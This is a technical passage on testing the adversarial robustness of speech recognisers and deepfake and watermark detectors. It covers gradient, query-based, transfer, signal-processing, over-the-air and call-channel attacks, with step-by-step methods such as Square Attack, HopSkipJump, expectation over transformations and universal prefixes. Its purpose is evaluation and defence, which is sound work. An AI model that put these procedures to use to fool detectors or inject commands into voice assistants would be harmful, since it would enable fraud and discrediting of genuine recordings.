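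An attack with a single step is weaker still. The *fast gradient sign method* moves every sample once, by the same amount, in the direction that raises the loss. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) used it on what appears to be the tiny version of Whisper. At an SNR of about 35 dB, WER rose only from 5.60% to 5.66%, while 200 steps of PGD at the same SNR took the tiny version to 103% in the 2022 study. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because *Decoding Deception* perturbed Whisper's spectrogram features instead of the waveform. Still, the single-step result alone would make the model seem far more robust than it is.

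The louder results in the same table have another problem. If every value moves by $\epsilon$, multiplying $\epsilon$ by ten must lower the SNR by 20 dB, but the table shows a drop of 9.5 dB. Either the $\epsilon$ labels or the SNRs are wrong. Recomputing the SNR from the saved recordings is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

The tester can check whether an attack has had enough steps by doubling the number until the result stops changing, and by restarting from several random perturbations. Removing a constraint is also a useful check, because it should never make a well-run attack weaker. When Liao and colleagues removed the penalties that keep their perturbation natural, WER fell, meaning the attack got weaker. Their search had probably not found the best perturbation in 50 steps, so 75.4% may understate the attack's strength.

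Comparing attackers with different amounts of information can also expose a weak search. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked three-second stretches of speech at 20 dB. One attacker heard only the speech before each stretch and used a language model to guess what would come next. The other ran PGD on the complete recording, which was meant to show the upper limit of the damage. The first attacker did more damage in 11 of 12 settings, with a WER of 35.6% against 17.0% in the most extreme case. Even a universal perturbation, made without using the recording, did more damage than PGD in three settings.

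Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of how useful the language model's guesses are. But PGD could in principle have found every perturbation that the other attackers used, so its 40 steps must have fallen far short of the strongest attack possible within the budget. An inconsistency in how the budget is defined may explain the shortfall. The text describes $\epsilon$ as a bound on the average level, while the equation defines it as a total length. If the code mixed up the two, the PGD perturbation would have been about 47 dB fainter than intended.

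A fainter attack should not do more damage than a louder one of the same kind either. In the 2022 study, limiting the change to each sample to 0.0015 gave an average SNR of 49 dB and a WER of 38.8% on the large version of Whisper, while the louder PGD attack at 40 dB reached only 34.1%. PGD at 40 dB may have missed better perturbations. But if the perturbation used its full allowance, an SNR of 49 dB would require speech with an average level of about 0.42, which is closer to the peak of a typical recording. The study may therefore have calculated this SNR from peak levels instead of average levels, in which case the attack was louder than it seems.

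### Gradients that carry no information

More steps don't help if the gradient is wrong or zero. Rounding is a common cause, because a small change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Audio encoders that turn sound into discrete tokens have the same problem, and so do most MP3 programs. The usual solution is to run the real step forwards but treat it as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient.

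PGD can also fail when a detector is so confident in the right answer that the answer's probability rounds to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD stays where it started and the tester records a failed attack. Computing the loss from the scores before they are converted to probabilities often avoids this.

A tester can check a gradient directly by moving the recording a tiny distance $h$ in some direction $u$ and comparing the change in the loss with the gradient's prediction:

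$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+hu)-\mathcal{L}(x-hu)}{2h}\approx g\cdot u$$

If the two sides disagree for many directions, the gradient is unreliable. It is also suspicious if random noise or a gradient-free attack does better than PGD within the same budget, or if PGD still fails when the budget is large enough for the attacker to replace the speech entirely.

The theorem about Gaussian noise gives a stricter check. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of a ten-second recording at 20 dB. Here the noise level is 0.01, so at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.0233 of an error, which is an SNR of 64.7 dB. If PGD starts from these copies and finds errors within that distance for far fewer than half of them, it has missed errors that must exist. Ford and colleagues also report that noise tests can distinguish defences that work from those that only make gradients vanish.

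### Relying on one loss function

An attack can use accurate gradients and still optimize the wrong quantity. Armory ran PGD on DeepSpeech 2 once to raise the loss on the true transcript and once to produce a random phrase of similar length. It measured both attacks against the true transcript, using 100 recordings for each.

| SNR | WER, untargeted PGD | WER, PGD aimed at a random phrase |
|---|---|---|
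| 20 dB | 46% | 103% |
| 30 dB | 46% | 102% |
| 40 dB | 33% | 88% |

The untargeted attack did less than half as much damage as the targeted one, although it should do at least as much because it accepts any wrong transcript, including the random phrase. Raising its budget from 30 to 20 dB made no difference, even though the transcripts were still mostly correct. One likely reason is that the attack can keep increasing the loss by making an already wrong word even less likely to be right, while the rest of the sentence stays correct. Targeting a different phrase forces the attack to change every word. A test of untargeted robustness should therefore include some random targets and report whichever attack does more damage.

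The denial-of-service study shows the same risk. Without the term that penalises the end token, the attack success rate on one model fell from 84% to 12%, so a tester who left out that term would have thought the model fairly safe.

Research on image classifiers offers general remedies. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposes running several different attacks that need no tuning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a checklist of common flaws, but warns that following it blindly is likely to do harm and that completing it does not guarantee a good test. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies the checklist by comparing attacks of 20 and 100 steps, plotting attack success against the budget, and running gradient attacks, a transfer attack and a random search.

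A tester can also check whether an attack is strong enough by planting an error for it to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to modify a network slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that fails on the modified network is too weak to be a good test of the original. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attacks used in the original evaluations failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

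The same approach should work for a deepfake or watermark detector, whose output is yes or no. The planted error has to depend on the detector's internal features. Otherwise the attack could find it without using the gradients the tester wants to check.

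## Testing through queries, substitute models and repeated trials

A company that rents a speech recogniser as an online service can't compute the model's gradients, but it can send recordings, called *queries*, and study the outputs. Some systems return a score, such as a detector's probability that a recording is synthetic, while others return only a verdict or a transcript. A tester can also compute an attack on a different, open model and send the service only the finished recording. The number of queries allowed belongs in the threat model, next to the limit on SNR.

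Developers with full access should run these tests too. The results show how much protection secrecy provides, and a search without gradients sometimes finds errors that PGD misses.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

A tester who can see a score can compute a loss from it and estimate the gradient one sample at a time. The tester raises the sample slightly, then lowers it, and divides the difference in the loss by the total change in the sample, the same comparison used to check a white-box gradient. This is called *zeroth-order optimisation* because it uses values of the loss and no derivatives. Each sample takes two queries. For a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples, one full gradient requires 320,000 queries, and 200 steps of PGD would take 64 million.

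Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, faced the same problem with images of 268,203 values each. Their attack measures a small batch of values, changes them immediately and moves on to another batch, prioritizing the values that matter most.

Another way to save queries is to change all the samples together in a random direction and measure the slope along it. Averaging $B$ such directions, each weighted by its slope, gives a rough gradient. For a recording with $d$ samples, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is about

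$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{B+d}}$$

With 100 directions and a 160,000-sample recording, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only 0.025, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. White noise typically has a cosine of about 0.0025 with the true gradient, so 200 queries, two per direction, are enough to find a small step that changes the loss about ten times as much as noise of the same power.

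The query count falls much further if the attacker has fewer values to choose. A filter with 64 weights needs only 128 queries for a full gradient, so 200 steps would take 25,600. A tester who considers only added noise could therefore conclude that an attack needs too many queries to be practical, when an attack using a filter would be practical.

Zeroth-order attacks fail when small changes to the recording leave the score unchanged. A detector that rounds its probability to two decimal places often returns the same number for both queries, which makes the estimated slope zero. A larger step may help, but the estimate is then an average slope over a wider region rather than the slope at the recording.

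Transcripts have the same problem, because most small changes leave every word unchanged. Aravindhan G and colleagues attacked Whisper using only its transcripts. As a score, they used the similarity between vector representations of the true transcript and Whisper's output. The attack reached its goal of a 50% WER on every recording, but at SNRs of 1.5 to 4 dB, where the perturbation has 40 to 71% of the speech's power. They give no query counts and no result for random noise at the same SNR, so it is unclear whether the search was more effective than random noise of equal power.

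### Searching at random

A tester can also do without slopes and simply keep any random change that helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this for image classifiers:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, each brighter or darker by the largest amount the budget allows.
2. Pick a square at random and shift everything inside it up or down to the limit.
3. Query the classifier. If the right answer has lost ground to the best wrong one, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
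4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the failure rate was 0.0% on ResNet-50, a standard network, and successful attacks took 73 queries on average. On VGG-16, another network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough to fool it.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels over the image instead of grouping them, keeping their number the same, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. They explain that these networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, so changes in the same direction add up when they are close together. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the classifier's parameters, but benefits from knowing how such classifiers usually work.

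For audio, Liu and colleagues treat a spectrogram as the image. If time runs left to right, a square is a band of frequencies lasting a few frames, and a vertical stripe is a brief burst at all frequencies. The search lowers the watermark detector's probability or the share of hidden bits it reads correctly.

Random search is also a good check on PGD, which can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose gradients were known to mislead attacks. Under one limit on the perturbation's length, PGD left the classifier with 79.6% accuracy after one run and 59.8% after 100 runs from different starting points. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced accuracy to 16.7%.

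Average query counts can mislead because they usually cover only successful attacks. In one comparison on ResNet-50, Square Attack averaged 616 queries and a rival attack 582, but the rival failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%, so Square Attack's average included harder images. On images where all the attacks in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and the rival 563. Testers should compare attacks on the same recordings and report failures alongside the averages.

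### Following the boundary with decisions alone

If the system returns only a verdict, most small changes to a recording have no visible effect. But when the recording is right at the boundary between two verdicts, a tiny change can switch the verdict. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this to find faint perturbations.

The attack starts by adding noise until the system fails. It then mixes this noisy recording with the original in different proportions, halving the range each time, until it finds a mixture that only just makes the system fail. Around that mixture $x_t$, it sends $B$ probes in random directions $u_b$ and estimates the best direction as

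$$v=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\eta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the probes and $\phi$ is 1 if the system still fails and −1 if it doesn't. The attack takes a step along $v$, shortens the step if the system no longer fails, and then moves back towards the original recording until it reaches the boundary again. Each round should make the perturbation quieter.

An attacker who sees only the system's verdict, not its scores, loses little information. On a flat boundary, 100 probes give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.020, compared with 0.025 for 100 slopes measured from scores. Most of the extra queries are spent returning to the boundary, which takes about 26 queries a round for a ten-second recording. Because the attack uses more probes in later rounds, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 25,000 for about 50.

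The table gives the median length of the perturbation on ResNet-50. Each image has 150,528 values, nearly as many as the samples in a ten-second recording.

| Queries | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 20,000 reduced the size of the untargeted perturbation by a factor of 11.6, or 21 dB. The attack had still not converged on these images after 25,000 queries. If a tester stops at 1,000 queries, the reported SNR therefore mostly reflects the query limit.

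Liu and colleagues suspect that the attack, which was designed for images, is less suited to waveforms. More iterations improved the sound quality of the attacked recordings when they applied it to spectrograms, but not when they applied it to waveforms.

Saving probes as 16-bit files can also make the attack fail. By default, the size of each probe is that of the current perturbation divided by the number of samples. For a ten-second recording with speech at a level of 0.1 and a perturbation 20 dB quieter, each probe changes a typical sample by about 0.00000006. One step in a 16-bit file is about 500 times as large, so saving the probe would erase nearly all of that change. A tester who has to upload 16-bit files needs much larger probes and should check that the saved files differ.

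Before running this attack on a speech recogniser, the tester has to define failure. "At least one wrong word" and "a WER above 50%" set different boundaries, and reaching the first usually takes a much fainter perturbation. If the system gives different answers to the same recording, a probe may also change the result by chance. Testers can check for this by sending a few recordings several times.

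### Transferring an attack from a substitute model

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation without querying the target. The attacker runs PGD on a substitute model that resembles the target, checks that the saved recording fools the substitute, and then sends that recording to the target. *ZOO* calls this setting "no-box", so readers should check whether a "no-box" result involved a substitute model or only ordinary processing such as compression.

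To see why transfer can work, consider a small perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that follows the substitute's gradient. It raises the target's loss by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attack has half the effect of one computed on the target itself. A poor substitute can thus be far better than random noise, whose cosine is about 0.0025.

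*TransferBreaker* tests a situation where a good substitute is easy to find. Organisations often *fine-tune* a public recogniser, which means they continue its training on their own recordings. They keep the result private, but anyone can download the original, or *base*, model. The study assumes the attacker knows the base model's parameters and never queries the private model. The attacker aims to cause errors of any kind while keeping the SNR at 27 dB or higher. For speech at a level of 0.1, each sample can then change by up to about 0.0045.

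The experiments covered Polish, Portuguese and Arabic and four public recognisers. The table averages the published WERs over the three languages.

| Recogniser | Fine-tuned, clean speech | Base model, attacked | Fine-tuned, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6% | 143.4% | 93.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | 18.3% | 114.7% | 100.4% |
| MMS-1B | 15.9% | 137.4% | 93.1% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7% | 148.3% | 83.4% |

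Over all 12 combinations, the attack raised the fine-tuned models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The base models did even worse, so fine-tuning gave some protection, but a recogniser with that error rate is unusable. *TransferBreaker* reports that the weakness persists after fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. If the base model is public, keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret therefore protects a recogniser much less than it seems to.

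These results don't show that an attacker could transfer a chosen sentence from the substitute to the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target makes any errors, while a targeted one needs both models to output the same words. The substitutes were also direct ancestors of the targets. A recogniser with a different architecture and different training data might resist the same recordings, and a test with a single unrelated substitute would reveal little about how well a closely related one would work.

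A more careful attacker can build a closer substitute. *TransferBreaker* also proposes a defence, which trains the private model on perturbations from the base model and on others that combine the two models' gradients. It then tests an attacker who applies the same defence to a copy of the base model, using separate data, and generates the attack on that copy. For six combinations of language and recogniser, this raised the defended models' WER 16 to 23 points above the level reached by the attack from the base model. On Polish, for example, Whisper medium's WER rose from 24.2% to 44.1%. A tester should therefore try the public base model, a fine-tuned copy and at least one unrelated recogniser as substitutes, report the most damaging result, and use noise at the same SNR as a control.

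### Attacks built from signal processing

Some attacks use neither a gradient nor a substitute, only a guess about how audio systems process sound. An early example is the Kenansville attack. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) suspected that recognisers depend on faint components of speech that people don't need in order to understand it. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, they altered the words "no evil" so that a recogniser transcribed them as "Kenansville", a town in Florida, which gave the attack its name.

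The attack splits the recording into components, such as sine waves of different frequencies. It removes those below a threshold, rebuilds the sound from the rest and sends it to the recogniser. If the transcript is still correct, the attack raises the threshold. If the recogniser fails, the attack can lower the threshold to reduce the damage to the sound.

The attack needs few queries because it searches for only one number, the threshold. Abdullah and colleagues report using fewer than 15, compared with hundreds of thousands for earlier black-box attacks on audio. If each query halves the range of possible thresholds, 14 queries narrow it to 1/16,384 of its original size. They also report that vowels were especially vulnerable and that they found no statistically significant difference in how listeners perceived normal and altered speech. Adding white noise did not achieve the same result.

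For sine waves, the SNR follows directly from what the attack removes. If $f_k$ is the strength of component $k$ and $W$ is the set of weak components that the attack discards, then

$$\frac{\sum_{k\in W}|f_k|^2}{\sum_k|f_k|^2}=10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}$$

At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack discards the weakest components until they add up to 1% of the signal's power. Armory tested the attack on DeepSpeech 2, which had a WER of 10% on clean speech. The table compares the attack with Armory's untargeted PGD.

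| SNR | Share of power removed by Kenansville | WER, Kenansville | WER, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1% | 27% | 46% |
| 30 dB | 0.1% | 11% | 46% |
| 40 dB | 0.01% | 10% | 33% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, Kenansville raised word error rate by 17 points and PGD raised it by 36. At 40 dB, Kenansville had no measurable effect. Kenansville has only one threshold to adjust, so an attacker has nothing else to try once the distortion limit rules out large changes. The comparison is rough because Armory used 1,000 recordings for Kenansville and 100 for PGD. PGD was also weaker than it should have been, since aiming it at a random phrase raised the error rate more than twice as much.

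Armory also ran Kenansville against a defended version of DeepSpeech 2, which did worse than the undefended one. Its WER was 13% on clean speech and 36% under the attack at 20 dB. A developer who tested the defence only against a different attack could easily have missed this.

### How repeated trials turn corruption into attack

An attacker can try many ordinary transformations, such as 20 compression settings on a watermarked recording, and keep the one that works best. If a randomly chosen transformation makes a detector fail with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent trials causes a failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, the detector would be 99% accurate in a corruption test, but an attacker who keeps the best of 100 transformations would succeed 63% of the time. With 300 transformations, the attacker would succeed 95% of the time.

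Independence usually fails because some recordings are easier to disturb than others. Suppose half of the recordings fail under 2% of transformations and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the best of 100 trials succeeds on only 43% of recordings, and more trials cannot raise this above 50%. In the extreme case, 1% of recordings fail under every transformation and the rest under none, so the success rate stays at 1% however many trials are run.

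Trying similar transformations also adds less benefit, because they usually succeed or fail on the same recordings, as with MP3 at 64 kbps and MP3 at 65 kbps. The formula can also underestimate the success rate. If exactly one of 100 transformations causes an error on each recording, each transformation succeeds 1% of the time on average, but trying all 100 succeeds every time.

Testers can measure the effect of having $n$ attempts by recording every result in a table with one row for each recording and one column for each transformation. They then choose $n$ columns at random, count the rows with at least one failure in those columns, and average the count over many random choices. To show that the most successful transformation works on recordings in general, they need to test it on new recordings, as with any universal perturbation.

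### Proteus, a search through everyday transformations

In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe a program that automates this search. All three work for Resemble AI, and they used it to attack the company's own deepfake detector. In an earlier project, DeePen, an analyst chose the transformations. Müller and colleagues say that time stretching, echo and noise were enough to fool both commercial and academic detectors in that project, but that choosing combinations of several steps by hand took too long.

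Proteus has 35 kinds of transformation, including codecs, noise, reverberation and simulated internet calls. Their different settings make about 110 variants. The program starts by applying single variants to a recording, keeps the chains that shift the detector's score most, and adds another variant to each. There are 12,100 ordered pairs of variants and about 1.3 million chains of three, so the program has to discard most of them.

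Before querying the detector, the program checks that the altered speech is still usable. Whisper's transcript of it must have a word error rate below 15% when compared with Whisper's transcript of the original, and speaker similarity must stay above 0.80. Of 17,405 candidate chains, 4,847 passed. The checks save queries and exclude transformations that would make the recording useless to the attacker. They don't replace a listening test, because speech that passes could still sound obviously processed and have about one word in seven changed.

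The detector's score runs from 0 for genuine speech to 1 for synthetic speech. The 100 largest shifts were all on genuine speech, and the most effective two-step chain raised a genuine recording's score by 0.99. Someone trying to discredit a real recording could therefore make it look synthetic without a speech generator. Genuine callers might also run into the problem by accident, because a call in an echoing room over a poor connection goes through similar steps.

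The finding rests on eight recordings, four genuine and four synthetic, so the 100 largest shifts are not independent evidence. If one unusually fragile recording produced them all, it had an even chance of being genuine. The paper doesn't report how many of these shifts came from each recording. It also doesn't report how many of the 4,847 chains changed the verdict, which readers would need to estimate $p$ for the repeated-trials formula or to compare the search with a random choice of chains.

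Müller and colleagues also argue that the order of steps matters. In one example, the second step raised the score by only 0.13 and the third by 0.51, which they take as a sign that the second prepared the signal for the third. That is plausible, but the example doesn't include the third step without the second. Running the third step with and without the second, on the same recording and with the same settings, would show whether it did.

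For longer chains, they propose a learning agent that uses a table of 1,260 entries to record which kind of transformation works best after which. They had not finished testing it, so there is no evidence yet that it beats the simpler search. They also say that they retrain the detector on successful chains and run Proteus again, but they publish no results from before and after retraining. No outside group has checked the findings, and the company withheld the chains' settings, which is reasonable for a live product but prevents others from repeating the test. The results are most convincing as evidence of a weakness, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own detector.

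### Setting a query limit

The query limit should be based on how many queries the expected attacker could make. *HopSkipJumpAttack* mentions that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 25,000 queries take 14 minutes, and the 320,000 needed for a full gradient take about three hours. A single account could send about 2.6 million queries in a day, so price and the total number of requests may matter more than the rate.

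A tester should report the attack's success rate at several query limits, such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per recording. If the rate rises steeply between 100 and 1,000 queries, a stricter limit on the live system might help. If it is already high at 10, restricting queries won't solve the problem. The supplier can lift the system's limits on a test account so that the tester can see where the success rate levels off.

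The query count must include queries used for starting points, failed attempts and restarts. In one test, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per run and 50 runs per image, or up to a million queries per image. Counting iterations instead can be misleading, because one iteration may use many queries. Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump for 10,000 iterations and describe 100 to 1,000 estimates in each. If every estimate was a query, they used about 10 million queries per recording.

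The operator of a live system can also look for many near-copies of the same recording, which are more suspicious than many unrelated uploads. Returning only a verdict withholds the scores that Square Attack needs. Neither measure stops an attack computed on a substitute model, and neither helps if the attacker can download the detector and test attacks offline.

### What a failed attack leaves open

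Random trials can at least give a rough upper limit on the risk. If 100 independent random transformations all fail on a recording, the chance that another one succeeds could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At 3%, an attacker who tried another 100 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. For a larger number of trials $n$, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row.

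This calculation doesn't apply to HopSkipJump, Square Attack or transfer attacks, because their attempts are not random samples of what an attacker could do. These attacks may fail because the system is robust, or because the search stalled, the file format erased the probes or the substitute was a poor match. The system's outputs usually look the same in all these cases.

A tester can get some idea of which explanation is right by running the same black-box attack on an open system that PGD is known to defeat. Suppose that on the open system, PGD succeeds on 95% of recordings and the black-box attack, with the same SNR and query limits, succeeds on only 10%. A 10% success rate on the closed system would then not be evidence of robustness, since the attack performs just as poorly on a system that is easy to break.

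## Testing attacks through rooms, microphones and codecs

An attacker who uploads a file controls every sample that the system receives. An attacker who plays the file through a loudspeaker does not, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound on the way. If $x$ is the speech and $\delta$ the perturbation, the system receives

$$y=h*(x+\delta)+n$$

where $h$ is the combined filter of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, and $n$ is background noise. The channel acts on the attack as well as on the speech, so a perturbation that always works in a file may do nothing after playback. Researchers call playback through a loudspeaker *over-the-air* delivery.

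### How a channel erases a perturbation

A calculated perturbation depends on all its samples pushing the model's score in the same direction, and a small delay can undo this. Suppose the attacker plays only the perturbation, from a separate loudspeaker, while someone is talking. Moving the loudspeaker back by 4.3 cm delays the sound by 1/8,000 of a second, which is half a cycle at 4 kHz. In a linear model, the 4 kHz part of the perturbation then pushes the score in the opposite direction. At 100 Hz the same delay is about 1% of a cycle and makes almost no difference.

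Reverberation adds many delayed copies of the sound, which strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. If the speech and the perturbation come from the same loudspeaker, they stay aligned with each other. But the room still filters both, and the recogniser may divide the sound into frames at different points than it did when the attack was computed.

Loudspeakers and microphones weaken very low and very high frequencies, including any part of the attack at those frequencies. Lossy codecs often remove a faint perturbation because they discard detail that listeners would not miss.

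Random background noise has to be far louder than a calculated perturbation to move the score as much, so it disrupts attacks less than one might expect. But if the attacker makes the perturbation as quiet as possible, the recording sits right at the decision boundary, and any noise undoes the attack about half the time. Making the perturbation slightly louder moves the recording further past the boundary, so the attack can withstand some noise.

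### Expectation over transformations

The standard remedy is to calculate the attack over many simulated channels instead of one clean path. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method, *expectation over transformations* (EOT), for images, because adversarial images often stopped working when a camera saw them from another angle. For a targeted attack on a recogniser $f$, the attacker solves

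$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

where $t$ is one simulated channel, $T$ is the distribution of channels and $y_t$ is the target transcript. In practice this is PGD with a few extra steps:

1. Choose the distribution, for example a set of room responses, device filters, noises, time shifts and bitrates.
2. Draw one or more channels at random.
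3. Pass the perturbed recording through each channel, run the recogniser and average the losses.
4. Take a PGD step on this average, with the gradient passing back through the channel as well as the recogniser, and draw new channels.
5. When the search ends, test the recording on channels that it never used.

Averaging favours the parts of a perturbation that survive in most channels. For example, if the perturbation may arrive up to $\tau$ seconds early or late, with all delays equally likely, a linear model's average response to a tone of frequency $f_0$ shrinks by a factor of

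$$\frac{\sin(2\pi f_0\tau)}{2\pi f_0\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is half a millisecond, equivalent to moving the loudspeaker 17 cm either way, the factor is 0.94 at 200 Hz and zero at 2,000 Hz, so the search will drop the 2,000 Hz tone. This leaves the attacker fewer useful ways to change the audio, so an attack that works in many rooms usually has to be louder than one that works only when fed to the system as a file.

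The original image method limits the average difference after the transformation, because an observer sees the transformed image. For audio, a tester can similarly report the SNR at the microphone as well as in the file.

A corruption suite already contains most of what EOT requires. Its room responses, noises and codecs can serve as $T$, but the tester should split them into two sets, one for calculating the attack and one for testing it. Running clean speech through the test set gives the ordinary corruption error rate, and subtracting this from the error rate for attacked speech through the same set gives the damage due to the attack. As with corruption tests, the report should list the results for each channel.

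### A speech recogniser attacked through the air

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used this approach to make Wav2Vec2 output a chosen transcript. He generated more than 700 simulated rooms by moving the walls, loudspeaker and microphone of a template that included a sofa and a curtain. He applied a 50 to 8,000 Hz band-pass filter twice, once for the loudspeaker and once for the microphone. He also added silences of random length around the recording so that the attack would not depend on where the frames began. He penalized, with weight $\lambda$, any part of the perturbation that the speech would not mask.

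Protopopov then played each attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The WERs below must be measured against the attacker's target transcript, since they fall as the attack improves.

| Simulated during the calculation | Exact target, $\lambda=0$ | WER, $\lambda=0$ | Exact target, $\lambda=0.15$ | WER, $\lambda=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, rooms and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 44% | 4 of 10 | 9% |
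| Rooms and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 45% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Filter and time shifts | 0 of 10 | 86% | 0 of 10 | 87% |
| Filter and rooms | 0 of 10 | 83% | 1 of 10 | 24% |

Leaving out the rooms ruined the attack. The filter's value is less certain, because ten playbacks are too few to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 20% one. With four successes in ten, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

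Protopopov concludes that masking made the attack more effective, but the longer calculation may be the cause. The search raised $\lambda$ only after the attack had produced the exact target in every simulated room. With the full simulation, the search therefore took 11.5 hours to reach $\lambda=0.15$ but only one hour to finish at $\lambda=0$. The one-hour attack had just reached its goal, so it had little margin. Running it for another ten hours without the masking penalty would show which explanation is right.

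An attack that had worked in every one of more than 700 simulated rooms worked at most four times in ten in a real room, so success in simulation is poor evidence of success in a real room. The perturbations were still audible as noise, and 10,000 steps took just over two days.

The study has no clean-speech control, so some of the errors may come from playback alone. Liao and colleagues, whose attack alters speech features instead of samples, included such a control. They played 100 English recordings from three speakers at a fixed volume through a loudspeaker facing a phone. The WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for attacked speech, so playback alone accounts for few of the errors. However, their attack was untargeted, and they tested only one indoor arrangement.

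### Attacks through internet calls

Calls add noise suppression, a codec and an unreliable network to the audio path. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested eight earlier attack methods with a conferencing program between the attacker and the recogniser, allowing each method its original number of queries. In ten attempts each, six methods never produced a working recording and one did so once. The eighth always worked, but its SNR fell from 15.3 to 9.4 dB. Some of the other seven might have done better with more queries.

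The team also found that all five programs suppressed low and high frequencies, and some had a dip near 2 kHz, probably from noise suppression. The output varied when the same file was sent repeatedly, even though no microphone was involved, so sending a recording through a call once tests only one of the ways the channel might alter it.

Their own attack sent every trial recording through a real call, so the search adapted to the actual channel instead of a simulated one. It started from a spoken command mixed into an everyday noise, such as a siren, and used at most 1,500 queries. All ten recordings worked for each of 20 combinations of conferencing program and commercial recogniser, at average SNRs of 10 to 18 dB. This is fairly loud, but at most about 1% of 95 listeners could identify the words in any clip. The study did not test the same command at the same level without the search,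 which would have been a useful control.

The attack succeeded ten times in ten on a good network, but five times in ten on a poor one with a bandwidth of 0.4 megabits per second, 6% packet loss and a delay of 320 milliseconds. Bandwidth, delay and packet loss changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The team also tested a longer path, in which a loudspeaker played the call and a voice assistant in the room picked it up. The table combines their results for two rooms and two loudspeakers, with 40 recordings at each distance.

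| Distance to the assistant | Worked at the first attempt | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 80% | 100% |
| 1 m | 58% | 95% |
| 1.5 m | 45% | 73% |

When someone else was talking in the meeting, the first attempt worked only 10% of the time, but every recording worked within ten attempts. Reports of success rates therefore need to include how many attempts the attacker had.

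### Prefixes that need no synchronisation

An attacker who adds a perturbation to live speech has to know the words in advance and match their timing almost exactly. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, avoid this by playing a short universal sound before the speech instead of over it. If $p$ is the prefix and $\oplus$ means that one sound follows another, their attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(p)\oplus x),\,y(x)\big)\Big]$$

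where $y(x)$ is the transcript that the attacker wants for speech $x$. The outer average covers channels and the inner one covers different speakers and sentences. Each simulated channel adds up to two seconds of silence on either side of the prefix, applies one of 271 measured room responses, and then adds a random band-pass filter and faint noise.

The prefix can affect later words because many recognisers, including Whisper, output one token at a time and base each token on the earlier ones. Sound at the start of the recording strongly influences the first tokens, and an error there can carry through the rest. If the prefix makes the model output its end-of-transcript token, the model stops before it transcribes what the person said.

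Liu, Innuganti and Yan tested prefixes that insert a phrase before an otherwise correct transcript, and others that replace the whole transcript. When the audio was supplied as files, insertion succeeded in an average of 97.6% of cases across 13 recognisers, and replacement in 93.4% across eight. Over the air, insertion averaged 91.5% and replacement 89.5%, but on only three and two recognisers respectively. For insertion, the table compares file and over-the-air results on the same recognisers. OmniASR is a multilingual recogniser from Meta.

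| Recogniser | File | Office, 42 dB | Apartment, 60 dB | Moving car, 66 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 98.7% | 92% | 90% | 83.3% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 98.0% | 91% | 84% | Not tested |
| OmniASR-LLM 300M | 100% | 95% | 92% | 76.7% |

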